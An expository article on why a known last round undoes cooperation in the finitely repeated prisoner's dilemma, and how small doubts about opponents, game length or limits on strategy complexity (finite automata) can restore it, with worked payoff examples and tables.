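# Small doses of irrationality as a source of cooperation in repeated games

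## Why a known last round undoes cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

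Many of the situations that the prisoner's dilemma represents, such as price setting by two rival firms or arms spending by two hostile states, recur. A player who will meet the same opponent again can respond to a defection today by defecting tomorrow, and the prospect of that response might keep both players cooperating. But in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players know the fixed number of rounds in advance, standard theory predicts that perfectly rational players will defect in every round, however many there are.

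### One round

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) uses payoffs that keep the arithmetic simple. Mutual defection gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation gives each 1. A player who defects on a cooperator gets *a*, and the cooperator gets *b*, with *a* > 1, *b* < 0 and *a* + *b* < 2. The last condition means two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than two who cooperate steadily. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, one player's payoffs are as follows.

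| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds half a point in either column, so a player can see that it is best without predicting the other's move or assuming the other is rational. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

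### Three rounds, then any number

Suppose the players play three rounds, see each other's move after each one, and care only about their own total payoffs. Backward induction solves this game from the last round to the first, treating play in later rounds as settled at each step.

No round follows round 3, so neither player can be punished or rewarded for what they do in it. Defecting adds half a point, so both players defect and earn 0. In round 2, both can foresee this. Neither can credibly promise to cooperate in round 3 in return for cooperation now, because keeping the promise would mean giving up half a point for nothing. Since round 3 will yield 0 whatever happens in round 2, only the payoffs of round 2 matter, and defecting again adds half a point. The same reasoning applies to round 1. The players therefore defect in all three rounds and finish with 0 each, whereas cooperating throughout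 would have given them 3 each.

The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. If both players will defect in the last *n* − 1 rounds whatever has happened before, then with *n* rounds left, a player's choice now cannot change the 0 points that the later rounds will bring. Each player therefore considers only the current round and defects. Since this holds with one round left, it also holds with two, and so on up to a hundred. In a game of a hundred rounds, each player forgoes the 100 points that mutual cooperation throughout would have brought.

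As Kreps and colleagues note, players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium, so the result does not depend on ruling out empty threats. Backward induction does rule them out, because it requires each player to choose well at every point, including points that play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium demands less, and some include plans to cooperate in situations that never arise. To see why the players still defect, suppose that an equilibrium includes some cooperation, and find the last round in which somebody cooperates. That player could defect in that round and all later ones, gaining half a point at once and getting no less than 0 from the later rounds, which is what they brought anyway. The player does better by switching, so the pair was not in equilibrium. Neyman, in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, observes that the result holds even for correlated equilibria,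 in which the players may first receive related private signals and act on them.

### When no round is known to be the last

Now let the game continue after each round with probability *p*. Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once, then defecting forever. Against it, steady cooperation earns 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *p*) on average. A player who defects at once earns *a* in that round and at most 0 afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

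1/(1 − *p*) ≥ *a*, that is, when *p* ≥ 1 − 1/*a*.

For *a* = 1.5 the threshold is one third. A game with that chance of continuing lasts one and a half rounds on average. Two grim-trigger players can cooperate throughout such a game, whereas two ideal players who know they will play exactly one million rounds cannot cooperate. Grim trigger's threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

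When a game has no known last round, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Under the folk theorem, almost any payoffs above what players can secure alone can arise in equilibrium if the repetition is long or endless. The theorem does not cover a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length, because the one-round game has only one equilibrium. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, point out that cooperation can survive a known last round if the one-round game has several equilibria, since players can then make a better ending depend on good behavior earlier. For the prisoner's dilemma, they propose that each player leave a deposit with a neutral intermediary and forfeit it by defecting. In the running example, any deposit above half a point outweighs the gain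 from defecting in the last round. Both solutions give defection a later consequence, and both work with fully rational players.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1983 that cooperation unravels even if the players share only the knowledge of an upper limit on the number of rounds. A shopkeeper and a customer cannot make more than a trillion transactions, so they know that they would defect in the trillionth, and backward induction leads them to defect in every earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the standard model also assumes the players know the chance of continuing after every round. They would then know the first round at which that chance is zero, so the shopkeeper and the customer would have to know today when their last possible sale will be. Kavka's argument is still logically sound under that assumption, but it is harder to apply to ordinary life.

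Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* that even an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. In that model, the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and with probability close to one they know it exactly.

### What the argument assumes

Backward induction requires players who maximize their payoffs exactly and can carry the reasoning through a game of any length. These facts about the players, and which round is the last, must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

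The longer the game, the more layers of knowledge about each other's rationality the players need for the argument against cooperation to hold. In the last round, a rational player defects without needing to know anything about the other. In the round before, the player must also be sure that the other is rational, since otherwise cooperating now might earn cooperation later. One round earlier, the player must also be sure that the other is equally sure about them. Each earlier round adds a layer, so a game of a hundred rounds requires ninety-nine. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's experiment, doubted that people could reason back through a hundred moves.

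The argument that a known last round undoes cooperation depends on players maximizing their payoffs exactly. If two grim-trigger players meet for a hundred rounds, each earns 100. The best either could do by changing strategy is to defect only in the last round, for a total of 100.5. A player who ignores gains of half a percent would have no reason to change. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an epsilon equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than some small amount, epsilon, by switching.

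### The dispute over common knowledge of rationality

Theorists disagree about whether the conclusion follows even when every assumption holds. Their standard example is the centipede game. In one version, two players take turns picking up one or two bills from a table that starts with five one-dollar bills, and the game ends when somebody takes two or the bills run out. Backward induction implies that the first player will take two bills immediately, so the second player gets nothing and three dollars go unclaimed. If each player kept taking one bill, both would end with more, the first with three dollars and the second with two.

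Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in every game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The theorem does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because its players move simultaneously, but it applies to a version in which they take turns, which raises the same difficulty.

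The difficulty arises when the second player finds that the first has taken only one bill, which a rational player was not supposed to do. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what they expect would happen if they left it. Leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which other players would be foolish to ignore. A theory that does not specify what those players would do next therefore cannot show that staying on the path is rational. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every play of the game. A player who sees that an "irrational" opening would bring cooperation from the other even has a good reason to open that way.

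*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) gives an answer for that game without assuming that players would act rationally at points they never reach. Suppose common knowledge of rationality allowed play to reach the third move, but no further. The first player would take two bills there, ending with three dollars and leaving the second player with one. The second player, knowing this, would have done better to take two bills at the second move. So play could not have reached the third move, and the same reasoning rules out every move after the first.

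The proof is sound, but Aumann uses "know" to mean absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability one because such a belief can still turn out false. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, show that if common knowledge is replaced with common belief of this weaker kind, backward induction no longer follows in general. They also find that Aumann's 1995 theorem and similar ones treat past deviations as slips that are irrelevant to future play. Similarly, Balkenborg and Winter, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994), find that the argument requires, at minimum, each player to know that players will be rational at later decision points, whatever happened at earlier ones.

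The argument therefore depends on what a player should believe after a surprising move. The move may have been a slip, or it may show that the opponent is a different sort of player. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces a similar disagreement between Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to two readings of the phrase "if this point were reached", and gives a model in which both results are true. This resolves the logical question but not which reading suits real players. Treating every surprising move as a slip becomes hard to accept in a long game. After fifty rounds of mutual cooperation, each player would still have to expect a defection in the fifty-first, though most observers would by then have changed their minds about the opponent.

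### Doubt about the other player and limits on one's own strategies

Two small departures from the ideal are relevant here, and each changes a different assumption. One is a slight doubt about what kind of player the opponent is. A committed type, also called a "crazy" or "behavioral" type, is a player who follows a fixed strategy regardless of the payoffs. For example, a player might always use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. A player's reputation is the probability others assign to that player being a given committed type.

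Suppose you think there is a 1 percent chance that your opponent plays tit-for-tat, and you expect a rational opponent to cooperate half the time in the first round. If your opponent cooperates, Bayes' rule raises your estimate to about 2 percent. If your opponent defects, the estimate falls to zero, because tit-for-tat never opens with a defection. A rational player may therefore cooperate to keep the other player believing that it might be playing tit-for-tat. Theorists study such play using sequential equilibrium, a combination of strategies and beliefs in which every move is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that had zero probability in the equilibrium, so the question that divided Aumann and Binmore arises there in a milder form. Kreps and colleagues first applied this method to a game about a chain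 store that fights off competitors, then used it to show that a small chance of tit-for-tat can support cooperation until near the end of the game.

The other departure leaves the players certain about each other but limits them to strategies that a finite automaton, a machine that plays by moving between a fixed number of internal states, can carry out. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the opponent's last move determines which comes next. Cooperating for ninety-nine rounds and defecting in the hundredth requires enough states to count the rounds. A machine with too few states cannot do this, and theorists have shown that such limits can make frequent cooperation an equilibrium.

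Aumann's *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995) lists "crazy" perturbations and players modeled as automata as separate topics. A perturbation introduces doubt about the opponent, which can change how two perfectly rational players behave, whereas an automaton's memory limit matters only if the players really have it. Both approaches also leave room for equilibria with little cooperation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so showing that they make cooperation possible does not show that agents slightly short of ideal rationality will cooperate more than ideal ones.

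## The case that a small doubt about the other player is enough

The 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues changes one assumption of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, play a known number of rounds. Column is rational, and both players know it. Row knows whether it is rational or can play only tit-for-tat, but Column does not, and assigns a small probability, δ, to the second possibility.

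The theorem is that in every sequential equilibrium of this game, the number of rounds in which either player defects never exceeds a limit that depends on δ and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. If the limit is 200 rounds, a game of 200 rounds might contain no cooperation, but a game of 10,000 must contain at least 9,800 rounds of mutual cooperation. This holds even when Row is in fact rational, which is nearly always the case. Every equilibrium of a long enough game is therefore mostly cooperative, whereas under the folk theorem cooperation is only one possible equilibrium among many.

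Kreps and colleagues note that the committed Row could also be a rational player whose unusual payoffs make tit-for-tat the best strategy. The results still hold, though the proof becomes somewhat harder.

### Why cooperating is a good bet

Rasmusen (2006) illustrates the result with an example in lecture slides for the textbook *Games and Information*. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points, and mutual defection gives them nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 points and the cooperator loses 5. The game lasts 10,001 rounds, and there is a 1 percent chance that Row plays grim trigger. Suppose that Row otherwise defects in every round, which is the most hostile strategy possible.

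Column could cooperate until Row defects and, if that never happens, defect in the last round. This earns 50,010 points against grim trigger and loses 5 against the hostile Row, for an average of 495.15. If Column defects from the start, it earns 10 points against grim trigger in the first round and nothing afterwards, so the average is 0.1. Column should therefore cooperate, despite being 99 percent sure that Row will defect at once.

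A rational Row would not be so hostile, because Column is going to cooperate and Row does better by cooperating too until shortly before the end, then defecting. Cooperating is therefore a good bet for Column even under the worst assumption about Row, and a better one if Row is rational.

With the payoffs of the running example, the same worst-case bet on grim trigger is worth making in a game of *n* rounds if the doubt is at least 0.5/(*n* − 0.5). That threshold is one third for two rounds and about half a percent for a hundred.

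### The proof

Let *q* be Row's reputation for being a tit-for-tat player, which starts at δ. Let *n* be the number of rounds left, including the current one.

A rational Row can reveal its rationality at any time by doing something that tit-for-tat never does, such as defecting just after Column has cooperated. It is then common knowledge that Row is rational, so backward induction applies to the rest of the game. Both players defect in all remaining rounds and earn 0.

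After Column defects, a rational Row defects too. Defecting earns Row more in the current round and cannot bring less than 0 later. Cooperating would reveal that Row is rational, because tit-for-tat would defect, and Row would earn 0 from then on. Rational and tit-for-tat Rows therefore both defect, so Column learns nothing from the reply.

Column can count on a minimum payoff. Suppose Column cooperated in the previous round, or the game is only starting. One option is to cooperate until Row defects and then to defect forever. Against tit-for-tat this earns 1 in each of the *n* rounds. Against a rational Row, the worst that can happen is that Row exploits Column once, which costs Column −*b*. Column's expected payoff is therefore at least

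*qn* + *b*.

If Column defected in the previous round, Row is sure to defect now. Column can still cooperate, accept *b* for this round, and regain Row's cooperation in the next if Row plays tit-for-tat. This lowers the minimum slightly, to *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.

Row can count on a minimum too, because a rational Row is free to copy tit-for-tat. A player who does this never falls far behind. When Column defects on a cooperating Row, Column gets *a* and Row gets *b*, but the positions are reversed in the round in which Column returns to cooperation. At any time Row trails by at most one such exploitation, or *a* − *b*. Subtracting this from Column's lower minimum gives Row at least

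*q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.

Now suppose that Column has just cooperated and a rational Row is thinking of defecting. Defection brings at most *a* in this round and 0 in all later ones. Cooperation brings at least *b* in this round, and after it comes Row's minimum for the *n* − 1 rounds that follow, which is *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a*. Cooperating is better if

*b* + *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* > *a*, that is, if *n* > (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*.

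Row's reputation cannot fall while Row plays tit-for-tat. So as long as more rounds than this remain, a rational Row plays exactly as a tit-for-tat player would. Column cannot tell the two apart, so *q* stays at δ.

The remaining possibility is that Column defects early in the game, when Column is in effect playing against tit-for-tat. If Column defects *m* times in a row and then cooperates, Column gets *a* in the first of these *m* + 1 rounds, *b* in the last and 0 in each round between. Steady cooperation would have given Column *m* + 1. Because *a* + *b* is less than 2, defecting always lowers Column's total, and the loss per defection is at least the smaller of 2 − *a* − *b* and 1.

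Column also has the option of cooperating throughout the early part, which earns 1 per round until Row's imitation may stop. An equilibrium strategy cannot earn less than that option. Since each early defection has a definite cost, Column can afford fewer than

(2*a* − 5*b* + 2δ) / (δ × min{2 − *a* − *b*, 1})

of them. Row answers each one with a defection in the next round, so at most twice this number of early rounds contain a defection. To be safe, Kreps and colleagues count every round of the final part as a round with defection and add the two figures. The length of the game appears in neither.

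They also prove a sharper result for efficient equilibria, where no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. In an efficient equilibrium, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ rounds remain. If somebody did, the players could reach a better equilibrium by leaving out that defection and carrying on as though it had not happened.

### What the bounds come to

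In the running example, where *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, Row's threshold simplifies to 5/δ + 2.

| Initial doubt δ | Row surely imitates tit-for-tat while more than this many rounds remain | Limit on rounds with any defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 166 |
| 0.01 | 502 | 1,606 |
| 0.001 | 5,002 | 16,006 |

A doubt of 1 percent therefore guarantees at least 8,394 rounds of mutual cooperation in a game of 10,000. But in a game of a hundred rounds, even a doubt of 10 percent guarantees nothing, because the limit of 166 rounds exceeds the length of the game. Most experiments and many real dealings are shorter than that, so if these bounds were close to the truth, the theorem would matter mainly for very long relationships.

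Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for efficient equilibria does not give a close bound on the number of rounds with defection. They give the extreme case in which δ = 1, so that Column is certain of facing tit-for-tat. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although Column should defect only in the last one.

### How much doubt a short game needs

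Short games can be solved exactly, and the simplest case has two rounds. Column defects in round 2 whatever happened in round 1, and so does a rational Row. A rational Row therefore gains nothing by building a reputation in round 1, and defects in that round too. Column's only reason to cooperate in round 1 is the chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player.

If Column cooperates in round 1, a tit-for-tat player also cooperates, and does so again in round 2, when Column defects. That brings Column 1 + *a*. A rational Row leaves Column with *b*. If Column defects in round 1, tit-for-tat yields *a* at once and 0 in round 2, and a rational Row yields 0 throughout. Cooperating is at least as good when

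δ(1 + *a*) + (1 − δ)*b* ≥ δ*a*, that is, when δ ≥ −*b*/(1 − *b*).

With *b* = −0.5 this is one third, which is not a small doubt. Row has no reason to imitate tit-for-tat when there are only two rounds, so Column has to rely on the committed type alone.

In the running example, a third round does not lower the requirement, but a fourth does. With δ = 0.2 and four rounds, a rational Row cannot always cooperate in round 1. If it did, Column would learn nothing from the cooperation and, with a doubt of only 0.2, would defect in round 2, so Row would have done better to defect first and collect 1.5. Nor can a rational Row always defect in round 1, because cooperation would then prove that Row was a tit-for-tat player, and a rational Row would want to cooperate to pass as one. In equilibrium, a rational Row cooperates in round 1 half the time. Column then sees cooperation with probability 0.2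 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and on seeing it raises Row's reputation to 0.2/0.6, or one third, the level at which Column is just willing to go on cooperating.

Column does better on average by cooperating in round 1. If Column cooperates, Row also cooperates with probability 0.6. Column then gets 1 immediately and can expect another 1.5 from the last three rounds: 1 in round 2 and 0.5 from the two-round game that follows. With probability 0.4, Row defects, and Column gets −0.5 and nothing more. The average is 1.3. If Column defects in round 1, it gets 1.5 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.9. Restoring cooperation afterwards would not raise this average, because Column would have to give up half a point to gain exactly half a point.

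The same calculation works for longer games. With these payoffs, every two additional rounds divide the necessary doubt by three.

| Rounds in the game | Smallest doubt at which Column opens by cooperating |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 or 5 | 1/9 |
| 6 or 7 | 1/27 |
| 8 or 9 | 1/81 |
| 10 or 11 | 1/243 |

A 1 percent doubt about the other player is enough for cooperation in a game of ten rounds, and a doubt of one in a million is enough in a game of 26. In a longer game with a 1 percent doubt, both players are certain to cooperate while more than ten rounds remain. Under the general bound, that threshold was 502 rounds. With a 10 percent doubt, the threshold is six rounds, compared with 52 under the general bound.

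The general bound is so much higher because it assumes the worst about Row in the final part of the game. In the exact solution, a rational Row who is close to the end sometimes defects and sometimes cooperates. Each time Row risks cooperating, Row's reputation triples, so it takes only a few such rounds to rise from 1 percent to one third.

Conlon's *Hope springs eternal* (2003) proved a more general result. Earlier work had shown that, for a doubt of size δ, cooperation is possible when the number of rounds is on the order of 1/δ. Conlon showed that on the order of log(1/δ) rounds is enough. Making the doubt a thousand times smaller then requires a fixed number of extra rounds, instead of a thousand times as many.

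The logarithm also appears in the chain-store game, in which an established firm fights early competitors to deter later ones. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 9* that deterrence lasts until the final log μ/log π rounds, where μ is the firm's initial reputation for toughness and π is a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the game's length. If π is one half, an initial reputation of 0.008 deters competitors until about seven rounds from the end. Rasmusen reports the same two numbers from an unpublished model by Robert Wilson, who wrote the 1982 paper with three others.

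All these figures are based on the assumption that Column suspects tit-for-tat or something like it. As Wolitzky warns, the prediction seems to depend on which committed type the theorist includes in the model.

### Whether the doubt would last

If there are no committed players, people should eventually find this out, and cooperation should then break down. Conlon mainly asked how long that would take. In his model, the world is either good, in which case each player has a probability δ of being committed to grim trigger, or bad, in which case nobody is. In each generation, players pair up to play a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. They have seen how earlier generations played, and they use Bayes' rule to update their belief that the world is good.

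When the world is actually bad, that belief falls by something on the order of δ² log(1/δ) per generation. When δ is 1 percent, this expression is about 0.0005. In a 19-round game that Conlon treats as representative, the belief falls by an average of one percentage point after a thousand generations. Rational players imitate the committed type for most of the game, so observers learn little from their play. A smaller δ reduces cooperation when the world is good, but it can also make cooperation more stable, because players are even less likely to discover that their hope is unfounded.

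Conlon still assumes a belief that committed players might exist. Guttman (1996), in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, tries to explain where such a belief would come from. He puts rational players into an evolutionary model of the finitely repeated game, so that the uncertainty about tit-for-tat players arises within the model. The model yields the testable prediction that people cooperate voluntarily more often in societies where they seldom relocate.

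### When both players know that Row is rational

So far, Column has actually been unsure about Row. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation doesn't require even this. Suppose there are three possible states. The probabilities below are only for illustration.

| State | Probability | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Can play only tit-for-tat | Cannot tell state 1 from state 2 |
| 2 | 0.9% | Rational | Cannot tell state 1 from state 2 |
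| 3 | 99% | Rational | Knows that Row is rational |

A rational Row cannot tell state 2 from state 3. In state 3, by far the most likely, both players are rational and each knows that the other is. But Row gives state 2 a probability of about 0.9 percent, and in that state Column would think there was a 10 percent chance of facing tit-for-tat. In a long game, that is enough for Row to imitate tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column.

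In state 3, Column knows that Row is putting on an act but has good reason to hide it. If Column defected early, Row could conclude that Column knew the truth, and the cooperation, which benefits Column too, would stop. Column therefore cooperates until near the end of the game.

Kreps and colleagues add a fourth state, which they make almost certain. In it, Row knows that imitating tit-for-tat does not fool Column, but Column is not sure that Row knows this. Column still acts as if fooled, hoping that Row has not noticed, and Row keeps up the imitation. The construction extends to any number of layers of knowledge. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player.

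The argument can apply even when neither player is committed to anything, each knows this about the other, and each knows that the other knows. An outsider who learned all this still could not infer that they will defect from the start. However, the paper only outlines these extensions and does not work out how many rounds each further layer requires. Cooperation "until near the end" may therefore require a very long game when the doubt lies many layers deep.

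### Doubt about what the other player enjoys

Tit-for-tat is a rule for the whole game, and no set of single-round payoffs, added up over the rounds, would lead a rational player to follow it regardless of what the opponent plans. Kreps and colleagues therefore ask whether a more ordinary doubt would be enough, where a player is unsure only how much the other values the results of each round.

In the second model, each player thinks there is a small probability that the other enjoys cooperating with a cooperator. For a player who does, *a* is less than 1, so they prefer cooperating with a cooperator to defecting. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5, for example, this player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and only 0.5 from exploiting the other, but still prefers to defect against a defector.

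There is then a sequential equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds. Each treats any defection as proof that the other is ordinary, with *a* greater than 1, and both defect from then on. An ordinary player cooperates in the early rounds to avoid giving that proof. In a continuous-time version of the model, one equilibrium has cooperation throughout.

This model needs doubt on both sides. If both players know for certain that Row is ordinary, and only Column's tastes are in question, Row will defect in the last round whatever happens. Column will defect too, because even a Column who likes cooperating does not want to cooperate with a defector. The last round is then settled in advance, and backward induction works as before. One-sided doubt was enough in the first model because a tit-for-tat player rewards cooperation regardless of what will happen in later rounds.

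Even with doubt on both sides, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If two players both enjoy cooperating, and know this of each other, the game still has two equilibria: both cooperate, or both defect. With the payoffs just given, such a player cooperates in the last round only if the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If each expects the other to defect, both do. Kreps and colleagues call this "boot-strapping" and concede that, although one might favor the cooperative equilibrium because it is more efficient, nothing in the model ensures that players will reach it.

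The guarantee in the 1982 paper comes from tit-for-tat, which cooperates on its first move and returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. Column can therefore always profit from meeting it, but has no such guarantee with a player who merely likes mutual cooperation.

### Doubt about when the game ends

Neyman's theorem in *Cooperation in repeated games* covers the case in which players are certain about each other but slightly unsure how long the game will last. With probability 1 − ε, the players know the number of rounds, *T*, exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order ε*T*, meaning that "everyone knows that everyone knows" holds through that many layers. The deviation of *T* from its expected value is also exponentially small.

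In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge almost always goes ten layers deep, but the backward argument for a game of that length needs hundreds. In Neyman's working version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players of a 1,000-round game could be wrong about its length by at most one round. That version established the result for Nash equilibria, and the published version extends it to subgame perfect equilibria, which exclude empty threats.

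Neyman's theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but because it applies to any one-shot game, it does not single out cooperation from the other possible outcomes. When the game is repeated and its length is nearly common knowledge, players can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. In the running example, they could cooperate steadily, but Column could also always cooperate while Row defects in every second round, which gives Row an average of 1.25 per round and Column only 0.25.

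The model in Salmi (2024), *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, makes the mechanism easier to see. Two partners work together until one of them leaves. Each knows when they will leave, but not when the other will. Each therefore knows their own last possible round, and will shirk in it. A partner who works loses *P* and gives the other *R*. With *P* = 0.5 and *R* = 1.5, the payoffs match those in the running example.

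Suppose the two departure dates are independent, and one partner knows she will leave after the next round. She will shirk in that round but wants the other partner to work in it, and the other will do so only after seeing her work today. Working today loses her 0.5 now and gains her 1.5 tomorrow if the other partner is staying beyond the next round, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the other staying is at least one third. More generally, both partners work until the last round whenever the chance that neither leaves is at least *P*/*R*. The condition is the same if neither partner knows any date, so knowing one's own deadline does not harm cooperation. If both dates were public, cooperation would be impossible.

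Independent dates are still far from common knowledge, so Salmi also lets the dates coincide with probability α. If α is high, a partner who is about to leave suspects that the other is also about to leave and will shirk tomorrow regardless. In that case, the simple strategy of working until somebody shirks fails. With the payoffs above, it can be an equilibrium only if α is below one half.

Cooperation still survives for any α below 1, apart from a few isolated values that Salmi sets aside for convenience. The partners always work while their own deadlines are far off, and start to randomize as the deadlines approach. If one partner keeps working during this phase, the other has reason to think that partner's deadline is later, much as a rational Row's continued cooperation raises the perceived chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player. As the chance of departure in any one round becomes very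 small, the partners' average payoff approaches that of full cooperation.

Salmi stresses that every partner in this model is selfish and rational, and that none resembles the committed type. If both dates were published, the partners would shirk from the start, whatever the dates were. Salmi therefore suggests that an organization facing changes may do better to inform its employees privately than to announce the news to everyone, since employees who are not sure that their colleagues have heard it still have a reason to cooperate.

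## The case that limited memory and computation are enough

Cooperation in the reputation models depends on a player's uncertainty about the opponent or the length of the game. Neyman (1985) showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that players can cooperate without this uncertainty. Both players know the payoffs, the number of rounds and that the other is rational, and both maximize their payoffs exactly. The only change from the standard game is a limit, possibly a very large one, on the complexity of the strategies they can carry out.

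Some limit on players' memory and computation is hard to deny. A strategy for a repeated game specifies a move after every possible history, so the number of strategies grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that this number for a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Nobody could carry out most of these strategies, yet the standard argument for defection treats all of them as available.

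### Strategies as small machines

Each state of a finite automaton prescribes a move, and a fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's move. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat each need two states.

| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
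| | Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |
| **Grim trigger** | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| | Punishing | Defect | Punishing | Punishing |

The two machines differ only in the entry that lets tit-for-tat return to cooperation. Rubinstein (1986) points out in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a player needs four states to punish a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgive it. In general, the smallest automaton for a strategy has one state for each different plan the strategy can prescribe for the rest of the game.

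The players choose their automata before the game starts, possibly at random among several, and can think about the choice for as long as they like. Rubinstein deliberately leaves out the effort of finding the best rule, and Neyman's model doesn't include it either. The limit therefore applies to what a player can keep track of during the game, not to how well the player reasons beforehand.

### Counting to the last round

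Against a tit-for-tat player in a game of *T* rounds, the best strategy is to cooperate *T* − 1 times and defect in round *T*. An automaton needs *T* states to do this. The opponent cooperates in every round up to the last, so the automaton receives the same input each time and has to keep count with its own states. If it were in the same state in two of the cooperative rounds, the same input would keep leading it through the same cycle of states, and it would never defect. Round *T* requires one more state, which prescribes defection.

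Now suppose that both players have at least two states but fewer than *T*. In the running example, two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium. As in the proof of the 1982 theorem, a run of defections followed by a return to cooperation loses points against tit-for-tat, in this case one point per defection. A run of *m* defections that lasts until the end of the game earns 1.5 points instead of *m*, so it gains half a point if *m* is 1 and loses at least half a point otherwise. A player can therefore improve on steady cooperation only by defecting in round *T* and in no earlier round, which takes more states than either player has.

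For a game of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, some of the possibilities are as follows.

| Plan | States needed | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 1 | 100 |
| Defect only in round 100 | 100 | 100.5 |
| Defect in rounds 99 and 100 | 99 | 99.5 |
| Defect only in round 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Defect in round 1, then cooperate | 2 | 99 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 2 | 50 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1.5 |

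Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the same range of sizes, using a rescaled version of the running example's payoffs. Aaronson argues that the backward argument fails because it relies on intermediate strategies that both players know neither can carry out. The exact range depends on the payoffs. With *a* = 3 and *b* = −1.5, defecting in the last two rounds would also beat steady cooperation and takes only *T* − 1 states, so the limit would have to be tighter.

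Too little memory also rules out cooperation. A player with a single state must either cooperate in every round or defect in every round. This makes the repeated game equivalent to the one-round game with larger stakes, so both players defect.

Only one of the players needs to have a limit. In a game of 100 rounds, suppose that Row has at most 97 states and Column has as many as it likes. Row plays grim trigger, and Column does the same except that it always defects in round 100. Column earns 100.5, the most that anyone can earn against grim trigger. Row earns 98.5, because it gains 99 points in the first 99 rounds and loses half a point in the last. Row knows that this defection is coming and could earn 99.5 by first defecting in round 99. But with 97 states, it can delay its first defection only until round 97, which would bring 97.5. Neither player can do better, so the unraveling stops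 after one round. Row is exploited in the last round but still earns far more than the 0 that two unlimited players would each get.

### Players with more states than rounds

Neyman's 1985 theorem also covers players with far more states than the game has rounds. It would have little interest if it covered only players too limited to count to 100. In Neyman's restatement, for any positive whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and each player's automaton is limited to some number of states between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

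If a million rounds is long enough for *k* = 10, the theorem implies that players with anywhere from 4 to 10^60 states have an equilibrium worth at least 0.9 per round in the running example. The theorem shows that a sufficient length exists but does not give its value.

With 10^60 states, a player can easily count to a million, so two tit-for-tat players would no longer be in equilibrium because each would defect in the last round. They need a strategy that leaves no spare states for counting. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes Neyman's idea as a "password to heaven," in which the players open with a string of moves that uses up the memory they would need to recognize the end of the game.

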